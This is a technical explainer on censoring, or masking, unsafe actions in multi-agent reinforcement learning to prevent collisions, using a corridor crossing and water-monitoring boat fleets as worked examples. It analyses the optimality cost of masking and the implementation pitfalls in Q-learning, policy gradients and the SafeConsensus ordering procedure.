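# Censoring Actions to Prevent Collisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning, and What It Costs in Optimality

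## Background: learning agents, collisions and ways to prevent them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error how to act in an environment they share. Engineers apply it to warehouse robots, drones, road vehicles and fleets of boats. When agents steer moving bodies, their errors include collisions with walls and with one another. Censoring, also called masking, is one way to prevent these collisions. It removes unsafe actions from an agent's options before the agent chooses. A mask lists which actions are permitted and which are forbidden in a given state. A good mask can keep a fleet free of collisions from the start of training, but one that forbids too much can remove an action that the best collision-free plan needs. The fleet then never finds that plan, however long it trains.

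### Learning from reward

The usual model for a single agent is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state s, such as a robot's position on a grid. The agent takes an action a and receives a number called the reward, r(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

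A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's task is to find a policy with a high return, which is the sum of all rewards with later ones counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps from now counts as 7.29. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) uses J(π) for a policy's average return. The goal of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy that maximizes J(π).

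Many algorithms choose actions using Q-values. Q(s, a) is the estimated total future reward of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each step, a Q-learning agent moves its estimate part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Once the Q-values are accurate, the agent only has to take the action with the highest one, but they start out inaccurate, so it has to explore. A common rule is to take a random action with some small probability and the action with the highest estimate otherwise. An unrestricted agent therefore learns which moves hit a wall by trying them.

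### Several learners at once

With several agents, the model becomes a Markov game. Each agent i has its own set of actions and its own reward, and the next state depends on the joint action, which is the combination of all agents' actions in that time step. In a fully cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Three boats with eight possible headings each have 8³ = 512 joint actions, and ten such boats have more than a billion. An agent also rarely sees the whole state. It must choose its action from an observation, such as its own position and whatever its sensors detect nearby, while other agents that it may not see choose theirs.

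Most of what follows uses one small example. Two one-lane corridors cross, forming a centre cell with one cell on each of its four sides. Robot A has to get from the west cell to the east cell, and robot B from the north cell to the south cell. At each step, a robot moves forward one cell or waits. The robots form a team, which loses one point per step for each robot that has not yet arrived, with no discounting.

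Suppose that B, early in training, waits in nine runs out of ten at the first step. If A goes forward at once, it meets B in the centre in one run out of ten. Later B picks up that waiting costs points, and now goes forward nine times out of ten. The same action by A in the same state now leads to a collision in nine runs out of ten, although the corridors are exactly as they were. In symbols, the transition probabilities that A experiences are an average over B's policy,

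P(s′ | s, a_A) = Σ π_B(a_B | s) · P(s′ | s, a_A, a_B), summed over B's actions a_B,

and they shift whenever B's policy does. Researchers call this non-stationarity. The standard convergence proofs for a single learner assume fixed probabilities, so they do not carry over to agents that each learn on their own.

### What counts as a collision

Write xᵢ(t) for the position of agent i at time step t. Four conditions cover most of the literature on grids.

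| Collision | Condition |
|---|---|
| Agent with obstacle | xᵢ(t) is a blocked cell |
| Two agents in one cell | xᵢ(t) = xⱼ(t) |
| Two agents swapping cells | xᵢ(t+1) = xⱼ(t) and xⱼ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) |
| Two agents too close | the distance between xᵢ(t) and xⱼ(t) is below a safety distance d |

The two middle conditions come from multi-agent pathfinding, the study of how to plan routes for many agents on a graph. Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, call them the vertex conflict and the swapping conflict. A swap needs a separate condition because the robots are in different cells both before and after the move, so checking positions only at whole time steps misses the collision. Stern and colleagues reserve "edge conflict" for two agents that travel along the same edge in the same direction, while *An Analysis of Constraint-Based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Algorithms*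 (2025) uses it for either direction, including swaps.

Planners also differ on whether they allow following, where one agent enters a cell that another leaves in the same step. Most search-based planners allow it, according to Stern and colleagues, but some other families of methods forbid it. Forbidding following also rules out swaps and rotating rings of agents. At the crossing, B can wait one step and enter the centre as A leaves if following is allowed, but has to wait two steps if it is not.

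Real vehicles have width, so collision checks need a safety distance. *Deep Reinforcement Multi-agent Learning framework for Information Gathering with Local Gaussian Processes* (Yanes Luis, Shutin and colleagues, 2024), the water-monitoring paper that uses the term "censoring methodology", treats two boats as being in the same zone when they are closer than such a threshold. A distance check can still miss a collision if it covers only the start and end of each move. For example, if two vehicles side by side, one cell apart, each move diagonally across the other's front, they are one cell apart before and after the move but in the same spot halfway through. *An Analysis of Constraint-Based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Algorithms* therefore also tests the robots' shapes at the midpoint of each edge.

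### Penalty, limit, censoring, override

In the crossing example, assume for now that collisions are counted but do not slow the robots down. If both robots go forward at once, they collide in the centre, each arrives after two steps, and the team scores −4. If B waits one step, they don't collide and the team scores −5.

The oldest remedy is a collision penalty, an amount p that the designer subtracts from the reward for each collision. Going together is then worth −4 − p. With p below 1 the best policy is still to collide, and with p above 1 it is to give way. The penalty needed also depends on how likely a collision is. Suppose B is present in only one run out of twenty and never gives way, and A cannot see whether B is there. Waiting loses A one point every time and going loses it p/20 on average, so p has to exceed 20 before the best policy is safe. Even a well-chosen penalty works only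 once robots have experienced collisions. Robots that choose between going and waiting with equal probability at each step, roughly as untrained robots do, collide in five runs out of nine. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) classes penalties as soft constraints, which usually lead to a safer policy but don't guarantee a safe one, and a trained policy can still fail in states unlike those it trained on.

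A constrained Markov decision process limits collisions instead of including them in the reward. The agent maximises J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d, where J_c(π) is the expected total cost, here the expected number of collisions, and d is a budget. At the crossing with d = 0.1, the best policy sends A forward at once and lets B go at once with probability 0.1, for an average score of −4.9. It uses the whole budget because each collision raises the score by one point. In constrained problems generally, a policy may need to randomise to hit its limit exactly.

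Limits and penalties are more closely related than they appear. A standard way to solve the constrained problem is to subtract λ times the cost from the reward and adjust λ during training, raising it when collisions exceed the budget and lowering it when they fall below. Kushwaha and colleagues describe λ as the price of violating the constraint. At the crossing, λ settles at 1, the value at which colliding and giving way are equally good.

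A limit on the expected number of collisions also limits the probability of any collision. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the inequality behind this: the probability of at least one violation is never greater than the expected number of violations. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a cost on the same principle. Over T + 1 steps, each unsafe step has a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1) and each safe step has a cost of −δ/(T+1), so the costs of a run add up to the number of unsafe steps minus δ. A policy that keeps the expected sum at or below zero is unsafe at some point with probability at most δ. This guarantee is good for many uses, but δ is not zero, so it still allows some chance of collision. A budget of zero would exclude collisions from the final policy, but an algorithm that tunes λ by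 counting collisions would still need some to occur first.

Censoring acts earlier. The robots have four joint actions in the first step at the crossing, and the mask removes the one in which both go forward. One step later, with A in the centre and B still in the north, it removes the joint action in which A waits and B goes forward. The robots explore the remaining joint actions freely, and the best result they can find is −5.

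An override lets the agents choose first. If both pick "forward", a separate component replaces the pair of actions with a safe pair, such as A moving forward and B waiting, before either agent moves. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish two versions. Replacement substitutes any safe action, such as a random one or a fixed emergency manoeuvre, while projection substitutes the safe action closest to the one the agent chose. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, and discrete moves may not have a sensible one.

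Censoring and override can rule out every collision, both during and after training, while penalties and limits on expected collisions, as ordinarily used in training, only make collisions rarer. Censoring and override guarantee safety only if the safety check uses a model that covers everything the real vehicles and their surroundings might do, the run starts in a state from which safety is still possible, and the check looks far enough ahead that some safe action always remains. A check that looks only one step ahead could let a car approach a cliff too fast to stop, because every step before the edge is safe on its own. Preventing collisions also doesn't ensure that the robots reach their goals. The mask at the crossing permits both robots to wait forever in a deadlock, where each blocks the other or defers to it.

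### Four words and several dialects

The terms in this area come from separate research communities. "Censoring" is rare outside the work on boat fleets. The common term in machine learning is "masking", which need not involve safety. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, define a mask as a state-dependent filter that temporarily disables illegal or irrelevant actions before the policy selects one. Their dynamic mask limits a simulated car to steering values near its current one, mainly so that it learns faster.

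The term "shield" comes from formal methods, the part of computer science that proves systems correct. A shield is a component that engineers compute from a model and a safety rule, and it can act before or after the agent chooses an action. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, call a shield "preemptive" if it gives the agent a list of safe actions and "post-posed" if it corrects the agent's choice. A preemptive shield is therefore a mask, and *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains its shielded agents with an off-the-shelf algorithm for masked learning. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, use the prefixes differently, with "pre-shielding" meaning a shield that is active during learning and "post-shielding" meaning one that is active during deployment.

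Control engineers use the term "safety filter", usually for systems with continuous states and commands such as speed and steering angle. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) gives the typical definition, in which a filter changes the intended action as little as possible to meet a safety condition. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) distinguish shields, which are computed on a finite abstraction of the system, from filters, which are computed on the original system. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2023) treats the two terms as synonyms. The important distinction for learning is whether the component acts before or after the agent chooses an action, and the name alone often does not make this clear.

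### Two optima

"Cost in optimality" is ambiguous until one says which optimum. The unrestricted optimum is the highest return that any policy can reach when nothing forbids collisions:

J* = max J(π) over all policies π.

The safe optimum is the highest return among policies that never collide:

J*_safe = max J(π) over policies π with Pr(no collision at any time) = 1.

Oh and colleagues define the best safe policy in this second way, with a probability of exactly 1. They observe that, in the constrained family, a budget of zero gives the safe optimum and an unlimited budget gives the unrestricted one.

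At the crossing, the unrestricted optimum is −4 and the safe optimum is −5. Suppose a cautious designer uses a mask that also forbids following, so that B has to wait two steps and the team scores −6. This is two points below the unrestricted optimum, but the ban on following accounts for only one of them, since any method that fully prevents collisions loses the other.

That loss can also be zero. If a collision jammed both robots for a few steps, giving way would be the best policy even without a rule, so the two optima would coincide. A rule against hitting walls often makes no difference to the optimum either, since driving into a wall seldom gets a robot anywhere sooner. The distinction between the two optima also reconciles two statements that seem to conflict. Wachi and colleagues write that demanding safety with certainty usually lowers the reward, while Oh and colleagues prove that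 a sufficiently permissive filter does not lower it in the long run. Wachi and colleagues compare a strict safety rule with a looser one, whereas Oh and colleagues hold the rule fixed and compare the filtered agent with the best policy that obeys it.

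## How forbidden actions are removed inside the learning algorithm

Even if a mask permits the best safe policy, the agent may never learn it. The learning algorithm has to apply the mask when it picks an action, when it explores and when it updates its estimates, and it is easy to miss one of these steps. This difficulty arises even with a single agent among fixed obstacles, where a map gives the forbidden moves in advance.

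### Censoring Q-values

In *Censored Deep Reinforcement Patrolling with Information Criterion for Monitoring Large Water Resources*, which preceded the work on fleets, Yanes Luis, Gutiérrez-Reina and Toral Marín (2022) trained a single simulated boat to sample water quality on Lake Ypacaraí in Paraguay. At each step the boat travels 675 metres in one of eight compass directions and takes a sample. Its reward is the amount by which the sample reduces uncertainty about the lake, or −0.5 if the reduction is negligible. A neural network receives three images (the navigable water, the path so far and the remaining uncertainty) and outputs eight Q-values, one for each direction. The network can give a high value to a direction that ends on land.

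Censoring acts between the network's output and the choice of direction. Each step of training runs as follows:

1. The algorithm works out from the map where each of the eight moves would end, and marks a move as forbidden if it would end outside navigable water.
2. The network computes the eight Q-values for the current state.
3. The algorithm turns the Q-values of forbidden moves into minus infinity.
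4. The boat takes the direction with the highest remaining value.
5. The algorithm stores the state, action, reward and next state in a memory, draws a batch of past experiences from it, and adjusts the network towards the learning target for each one.

Suppose the boat is just south of the shore and, for simplicity, can only go north, east, south or west. The network assigns these actions values of 3.0, 1.4, 0.6 and 0.9. Without censoring, the boat would go north, the action with the highest value, and run aground. Censoring sets north's value to minus infinity, so the boat goes east instead.

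The first step checks only where a move ends, so it would miss a narrow spit of land on the way.

Forbidden actions must also be removed from exploration. Agents commonly explore by making occasional random moves, which are chosen without using the Q-values, so censoring the Q-values doesn't prevent forbidden ones. In the version of the boat that explored this way, the share of random moves fell from 100% at the start of training to 5%. If three of eight directions are forbidden and the random draw ignores the mask, the boat heads for land in 37.5% of steps at the start and still in about 2% at the end. The solution is to draw only from permitted moves. *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules* (2023) does this for a puzzle game, and Ali, Tirel and Hashim (2025) do it for factory scheduling in *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning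 for General Industrial Assembly Lines*.

Yanes Luis and colleagues got better results with a noisy network, which adds random amounts to its weights each time it runs, so the Q-values vary slightly and the preferred direction varies with them. Because the noise enters before the censoring, the boat can explore without a separate rule for random moves. The designers could also drop the collision penalty from the reward, along with the rule for how many collisions end a training run.

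### Replace or add, but never multiply

Step 3 in the paper is a multiplication. A censoring function η equals 1 for a permitted move and −∞ for a forbidden one, and the censored value is η(s, a) · Q(s, a). This works only if the forbidden move has a positive Q-value. If north is forbidden and has a Q-value of −0.3, the product is (−∞) × (−0.3) = +∞, and the boat picks north over every permitted move. A Q-value of zero gives an undefined product, which a computer records as "not a number" and cannot rank against the other values.

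Multiplying a forbidden move's Q-value by zero does not reliably exclude it, because the resulting value of 0 is the highest whenever all the permitted moves have negative values. Adding minus infinity to the Q-value works if that value is finite, and so does overwriting it with minus infinity.

| Network's value for north | Multiplied by −∞ | Multiplied by 0 | Overwritten with −∞, or −∞ added |
|---|---|---|---|
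| 3.0 | −∞ | 0 | −∞ |
| 0 | undefined | 0 | −∞ |
| −0.3 | +∞ | 0 | −∞ |

Negative values can easily occur here. The boat loses 0.5 for every redundant move, and late in a mission most nearby moves may be redundant. The network's last layer can also output any real number. Because the boat never tries forbidden moves, the signs of their estimated values depend on the initial weights and on how updates for other moves change those estimates.

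The paper reports no collisions during the boat's censored training, which suggests that the software overwrote the values and that only the printed formula is wrong. But a reader who programs the formula as printed will get a boat that steers toward the shore. Ali and colleagues set infeasible Q-values directly to minus infinity. The program in *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules* replaces them with a number below every valid Q-value, which has the same effect on the choice of action.

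### The mask of the next state

The second pitfall is in the learning target of step 5, y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), and is harder to notice because the boat still never hits anything. Ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum over all actions a′. A censored agent can take only the moves permitted in the next state s′, so the maximum has to be limited to those moves. The printed algorithm instead applies the mask for the current state s inside the maximum.

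Take the boat one move further south, in open water, where every direction is allowed. It goes north, earns 0.5, and arrives at the spot just below the shore with the values from before: 3.0 for north, 1.4 for east, 0.6 for south and 0.9 for west. North is forbidden there. With γ = 0.9, the two masks give

- mask of the next state: y = 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.76
- mask of the current state: y = 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.20

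Suppose the true value of going east from the open water is 2.5. A boat trained with the right target learns to go east, but one trained with the wrong target goes north, because that target assumes a follow-up move that the mask will block. The second boat loses 0.74 each time.

More training does not reliably correct this. When an ordinary Q-learning agent overrates a move, it tries the move, gets less than it expected and lowers the estimate. The censored boat never tries to go north from the spot below the shore, so no experience of that move enters its memory. The estimate of 3.0 changes only as a side effect of updates to other values that share its weights.

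The error can also make the target too low. Suppose a headland blocks the east, and the boat goes north past it, again earning 0.5. From the new position, east is open and worth 2.0, while the next best direction is worth 1.2. The correct target is 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 2.30. The old mask still rules out east and gives 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.58, so the boat undervalues rounding the headland. The mistake distorts values near obstacles, where the mask matters. It has no effect in the middle of a lake, where the two masks are identical, which may be why it is easy to overlook.

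If the target also used the printed multiplication, a masked direction with a negative value would make the target plus infinity. One such experience would make the error infinite and ruin the network. This is another reason to think the working code differed from the printed formula.

Some implementations leave the mask out of the target. For example, suppose a robot in a corridor loses one point per step until it reaches the exit, with no discounting. It can go forward, wait or turn into the wall, and the mask forbids the turn. Its Q-values are stored in a table and start at 0. Three steps from the exit, the true values are −3 for going forward and −4 for waiting. But the forbidden turn keeps its initial value of 0, which is higher than any true value in the corridor. Every target therefore becomes −1 + 0, and every permitted move in every cell settles at −1, so the learned values give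 the robot no reason to prefer going forward over waiting.

*Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* (Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) analyses a more general problem, in which the available actions vary at random from visit to visit. In one example with two states, the agent can stay in the first state or go to the second, and earns ½ either way. In the second state, "down" earns 0 and "up" earns 1, and both lead back to the first, but "up" is available only with probability p. A naive agent computes its values as if every action were always available, and checks which ones are available only when it acts. It always leaves the first state because its values assume that "up" will be available. If p is zero, "up" is permanently blocked, as it would be by a wall, and the agent alternates between earning ½ and 0, an average of ¼ per step. Staying in the first state would earn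 ½ per step, so the naive agent loses half of what it could have earned, even though it never attempts a forbidden action.

Boutilier and colleagues also prove that Q-learning converges with probability 1 to the optimal values when the update takes the maximum over the actions available in the next state, provided that rewards are bounded and the learning rates meet the usual conditions for every pair of state and action. A fixed map is the special case in which the available set depends only on the state. The proof covers Q-values stored separately for each state. It does not extend to neural networks, for which even unmasked Q-learning has no general guarantee of this kind, though Boutilier and colleagues say they have applied the same update to networks in advertising and recommendation systems.

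When the program replays an old experience, it needs the next state's mask. With a fixed map, it can recompute the mask from the boat's position. If the permitted moves depend on anything else, it has to store the mask with the experience. *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), on obstacle avoidance, restricts the learning target to valid actions. Ali and colleagues assign minus infinity to forbidden actions both when choosing an action and when learning.

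### Masking the scores of a policy

Policy-gradient methods do not choose the action with the highest Q-value. Their network outputs a score l for each action, also called a logit, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(l_a) / Σ exp(l_b), summed over all actions b.

The agent draws its action from these probabilities. Training then adjusts the network so that actions with good returns become more likely.

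To mask an action, the program sets its score to minus infinity before applying the softmax. Since exp(−∞) = 0, the action gets a probability of zero, and the others divide the whole probability among themselves. Suppose that a robot has a wall to the north and that its network gives the four directions these scores:

| Direction | Score | exp(score) | Probability without mask | Probability with mask |
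|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1.39 | 4 | 0.40 | 0 |
| East | 1.10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| South | 0.69 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| West | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The probabilities of the permitted directions stay in the ratio 3:2:1. Exploration needs no separate rule because the agent draws every random action from the masked probabilities.

Papers write the same operation in several ways. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) replaces a forbidden action's score with a large negative number such as −10⁸, whose exponential a computer rounds to zero. *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) adds to each score the logarithm of the mask, which is 0 for a permitted action and tends to −∞ for a forbidden one. *No Prior Mask* (2023) works on the probabilities after the softmax, setting those of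 forbidden actions to zero and dividing the rest by the probability that remains. If the forbidden actions had a total probability of 0.40 and east had 0.30, east gets 0.30 / (1 − 0.40) = 0.50.

Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the probabilities by 1 or 0 and rescale them. This is safe because a probability can't go below 0. The formula in *BPS spectroscopy with reinforcement learning* (2025), a physics paper, multiplies scores by 1 or 0 instead, which fails because a forbidden action with a score of 0 still has a weight of exp(0) = 1. In the example, the robot would drive into the wall in one step out of seven. The text beside the formula mentions a better alternative, which is to give forbidden actions a sufficiently negative score.

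All these methods need at least one permitted action, and they fail differently without one. If every score is −∞, the softmax divides zero by zero. If the program overwrites every score with −10⁸, the scores are all equal and the robot picks a forbidden action uniformly at random. If it adds −10⁸ to every score instead, the number cancels out and, apart from rounding, the policy is the same as with no mask. The last two failures raise no error message, so a program should check that the mask permits at least one action. On a fixed map, the boat on Lake Ypacaraí always has a permitted action after its first move, since it can go back the way it came. *EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a mask to keep a division of goods fair after every assignment, and proves that some permitted choice always exists in that problem.

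### Why the masked gradient is correct

Policy-gradient methods estimate in which direction to change the network's parameters θ so that the average return J rises. The standard estimate averages, over the actions that the agent took,

∇ log π(a | s) · G,

where G is the return that followed. The symbol ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to the parameters. The policy gradient theorem guarantees that this average is the true gradient of J, on the condition that π is the policy that acted and that it is differentiable in θ. A mask comes from outside the network, so it is fair to ask whether the theorem still holds.

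Huang and Ontañón prove that the policy gradient theorem still applies when actions are masked. They treat the mask as part of the policy. In a given state, the mask either leaves an action's score unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both functions are differentiable. Which one applies depends on the state and not on the policy's parameters θ, so the masked policy πᵐ is also differentiable, as the theorem requires.

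The calculation is short enough to do in full for a single decision, where the average return is J = Σ πᵐ(a) G(a). Its gradient is

∇J = Σ ∇πᵐ(a) · G(a).

A forbidden action has πᵐ(a) = 0 whatever the parameters are, so its derivative is zero and its term drops out. For the permitted actions, ∇πᵐ(a) = πᵐ(a) ∇ log πᵐ(a), and so

∇J = Σ πᵐ(a) · ∇ log πᵐ(a) · G(a), summed over permitted actions.

This is the average of ∇ log πᵐ(a) · G(a) over actions drawn from πᵐ, which are the actions the robot takes. Estimating it therefore requires no samples of forbidden actions.

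It remains to see what the gradient does to each score. For a permitted action a,

log πᵐ(a) = l_a − log Σ exp(l_b), summed over permitted actions b.

The derivative with respect to the score of the chosen action is 1 − πᵐ(a). For any other permitted action i it is −πᵐ(i), and for a forbidden action it is zero, because the forbidden score does not appear in the expression. If the robot goes east and gets a return of 1, the update raises the score for east by 0.50, lowers south by 0.33 and west by 0.17, and leaves north unchanged. Huang and Ontañón give an example with four equal scores and the third action masked, and get 0.67 for the chosen action, −0.33 for each of the other two permitted actions and 0 for the masked one.

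The proof requires the mask to stay fixed while the policy's parameters change. A mask that comes from a map meets this condition automatically. Han and colleagues learn their mask during training but freeze it during each policy update. The proof shows only that each update, on average, points in a direction that improves the policy that obeys the mask. Gradient ascent can still stop at a local optimum, as it can without a mask.

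### When only the sampling is masked

A programmer can easily apply the mask where the agent draws its action and forget it where the algorithm computes the gradient. The robot then behaves safely, and nothing looks wrong. But the gradient now uses the unmasked probabilities, which belong to a policy that never acted. When the robot goes east and gets a return of 1, the updates compare as follows:

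| Score | Mask in both places | Mask in sampling only |
|---|---|---|
| North (forbidden) | 0 | −0.40 |
| East (chosen) | +0.50 | +0.70 |
| South | −0.33 | −0.20 |
| West | −0.17 | −0.10 |

Applying the mask only in sampling biases the average update. Suppose that all three permitted directions give a return of 1, so there is nothing to learn. With the mask in both places, the average update is zero for every score. With the mask in sampling only, the average update for each score is πᵐ − π, which is −0.40 for north, +0.20 for east, +0.13 for south and +0.07 for west. East's score rises more than west's, although the two are equally good, because east was already more likely. If all three directions give −1 instead, the signs flip, so the preferences among permitted moves become more even and the score of the forbidden move rises.

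Most modern methods weaken this effect by subtracting a baseline from the return, which is an estimate of the agent's average return from that state. If the baseline were exact, the quantities that multiply the gradient would average to zero over the permitted moves, so the masked and unmasked formulas would agree on average and the bias would vanish at the first update. Early in training, however, the baseline is far from exact.

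When a forbidden action's score drifts, it can also harm the policy in other states, because the network uses the same weights for many states. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that train without a mask. Lowering an action's probability where it is invalid also lowers it in states the agent has not reached yet, including states where the action is needed. The paper's example is an action for descending stairs, which the agent needs only at the end of a corridor. In a simplified model, the paper proves that the action's probability is at most e^(−K)/n when the agent first reaches the stairs, where n is the number of actions and K is the sum of the downward pushes along the way. The theorem does not cover an agent that applies the mask only when sampling, but positive returns also push down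 that agent's forbidden scores through the shared weights.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the policy-gradient algorithm that most of these papers use, has a further problem if the mask is applied when the robot acts but not when the policy is updated. PPO reuses each batch of experience for several updates and limits how far the policy changes by tracking the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. With a typical setting, it stops raising the probability once the ratio is above 1.2 and stops lowering it once the ratio is below 0.8. If the program stored a masked probability of 0.50 when the robot went east, and then computes the new probability without the mask as 0.30, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6 before any learning has taken place. If going east turned out well, the update goes ahead. If it turned out badly, PPO treats the probability as already lowered enough and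 makes no correction, so the robot fails to learn from many of its mistakes.

Using unmasked probabilities on both sides of the ratio brings its starting value back to 1, but PPO then limits the change in the wrong policy. Suppose north is forbidden and its unmasked probability falls from 0.40 to nearly zero, while east's rises from 0.30 to 0.50. The ratio for east reaches 1.67, although the robot's behaviour has not changed. The remedy is to compute both probabilities under the mask that was in force when the robot acted, as Yang and colleagues and Han and colleagues do. The entropy bonus, a small reward for randomness that many implementations add to keep the agent exploring, should also be computed under the mask. Without the mask, the bonus rewards the network for putting probability on forbidden moves.

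Huang and Ontañón tested masking only during sampling, which they call naive masking, in a small strategy game where the agent harvests resources. On the smallest map, of 4 × 4 cells, the correctly masked agents reached the target return after 9% of training and the naive agents after 12%. On the largest map, of 24 × 24 cells, they took 18% and 49% of training, respectively. The naive agents' policies also changed far more between updates than any other agents' in the study. Their final returns were still close to those of the correctly masked agents on the three larger maps. On the smallest map, the naive agents had a higher final return, 59.6 against 40, because they learned to cross the map for extra resources.

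Four runs per setting in a single game are weak evidence about final performance. The slower, more erratic learning is expected when the gradient belongs to a different policy, and the baseline may explain why the naive agents learned as well as they did.

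## Agents that choose at the same time

A boat can use a map to rule out moves that end on land, but the map doesn't show where other boats are about to go. At the crossing, the centre is empty when robots A and B start, so a mask computed from present positions lets both go forward, and they collide. If B waits instead, the same mask wrongly stops it from following A one step later, because the centre is still occupied when the mask is computed. Whether a move is safe depends on where the other robots will be after the step, and they are still choosing their moves.

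Masking joint actions solves this problem exactly, but a large fleet has too many joint actions to check. In many designs, the agents instead choose one after another within a time step and then all move together. Each agent can then censor moves that would collide with those already chosen. The agents must communicate to do this, and the order in which they choose becomes part of the fleet's policy.

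### The SafeConsensus procedure

Yanes Luis and colleagues call their version, from the 2024 paper on boat fleets, SafeConsensus. Up to three boats sample the water of Lake Ypacaraí. Each moves 580 metres per step in one of eight directions, and no two may come within 300 metres of each other. All boats use the same neural network. Its input is five images: the estimated pollution, the uncertainty of that estimate, the navigable water, the boat's own position and the positions of the others. A time step runs as follows:

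1. Each boat computes its eight Q-values.
2. The procedure sorts the boats by their highest Q-value, largest first.
3. The first boat takes its best move among those that stay clear of land, and ignores the other boats.
4. The next boat works out where each of its moves would end. It censors any move that ends on land or too near a position that an earlier boat has claimed, and takes the best of the rest. Any remaining boat does the same.
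5. Once every boat has chosen, they all move and take their samples.

The boat with the highest expected reward chooses first. The boats' values can be compared because one network produces them all. If each boat had its own network, a boat whose network overestimated everything would always choose first. Exploration follows the same steps with random numbers in place of the Q-values, so the order and the preferences are random, but the spacing rule still applies.

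The printed pseudocode has the distance condition backwards. It requires each later boat to end *at most* 300 metres from every claimed position, which would keep the boats close together. The surrounding text describes the opposite, so the inequality sign is almost certainly a misprint.

The printed learning target has two omissions. It reads

y = γ Q′(s′, argmax Q(s′, a)),

where the network Q picks the next action and Q′, a slowly updated copy, evaluates it. The reward r is missing. With this target the estimates would refer only to one another, and the only consistent solution would be zero for every move. The general formula earlier in the paper does include the reward, so this too looks like a slip. The other omission is the censoring, since the maximum runs over all eight moves, including those that the boat will not be allowed to make.

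*Variational model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Non-Homogeneous Patrolling aquatic environments* (Yanes Luis, Basilico and colleagues, 2025) uses SafeConsensus with four boats. Its printed target restores the reward, but the distance condition is still reversed and the maximum still includes censored actions. If the software matches the formula, boats can overvalue positions in open water as well as near land, because the target can use the value of follow-up moves that another boat will block.

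To correct the target for the other boats, the program must rerun SafeConsensus in the next state of every replayed experience. It can rebuild the other boats' observations by exchanging position markers, because the observations differ only in which boat counts as "own". But it then has to run the network once per boat for each experience.

### What the order costs

Suppose that two boats both want the same place, and that their Q-values are as follows.

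| | Contested place | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Boat A | 10 | 9 |
| Boat B | 8 | 0 |

SafeConsensus lets A choose first because 10 is greater than 8. A takes the contested place, B gets its alternative, and the total is 10. If A had given way, the total would have been 9 + 8 = 17. Both outcomes are equally safe, so the loss of 7 comes entirely from the order in which the agents chose.

The procedure compares the values of the boats' best moves, but it should compare how much each boat would lose by giving up its best move. A would lose 1 and B would lose 8. When two boats compete for one place and their alternatives don't interfere, letting the boat with more to lose go first always gives the better total.

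Sometimes no order leads to the best safe joint action. Suppose each of two boats has a move worth 10, a move worth 9 and otherwise only moves worth 0. Each boat's best move comes too close to both of the other's good moves, but the two moves worth 9 are compatible. Whichever boat chooses first takes 10 and leaves the other with 0, although the best safe pair is worth 18. Finding that pair requires comparing joint actions. Three boats have only 512 of them, and since the Q-values are already known, the comparison only requires adding them up and checking distances. At that fleet size, the greedy order saves very little computation.

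If no Q-value is negative and every boat has an allowed move, the greedy order achieves at least 1/N of the best possible total for N boats, because the first boat gets the highest value in the fleet and no boat can get more than that. With two boats the limit is half, and the example above, at 10 out of 17, is not far above it. A fixed order has no such limit, because a boat that stands to gain 1 could block one that stands to gain 100.

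These totals are also only a proxy for the fleet's reward. Each Q-value estimates one boat's own future reward, and boats that sample overlapping areas split the credit, so the pair of moves with the highest total may not be the best for the mission.

### Boxed in, or face to face

The last boat to choose may have no allowed move. The boats have no action for staying in place, and the procedure does not define what a boat does when all eight of its moves are forbidden.

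In open water this can't happen to a fleet of three. Moves in neighbouring directions end 444 metres apart, and a claimed position can be within 300 metres of at most two of these end points, so two earlier boats can block at most four of the eight moves. Near the shore, land may rule out the other four. A boat at the head of a narrow inlet may have only one way out, and an earlier boat can block it by claiming a position nearby. A fleet of five could get stuck even in open water, since four boats can block all eight moves.

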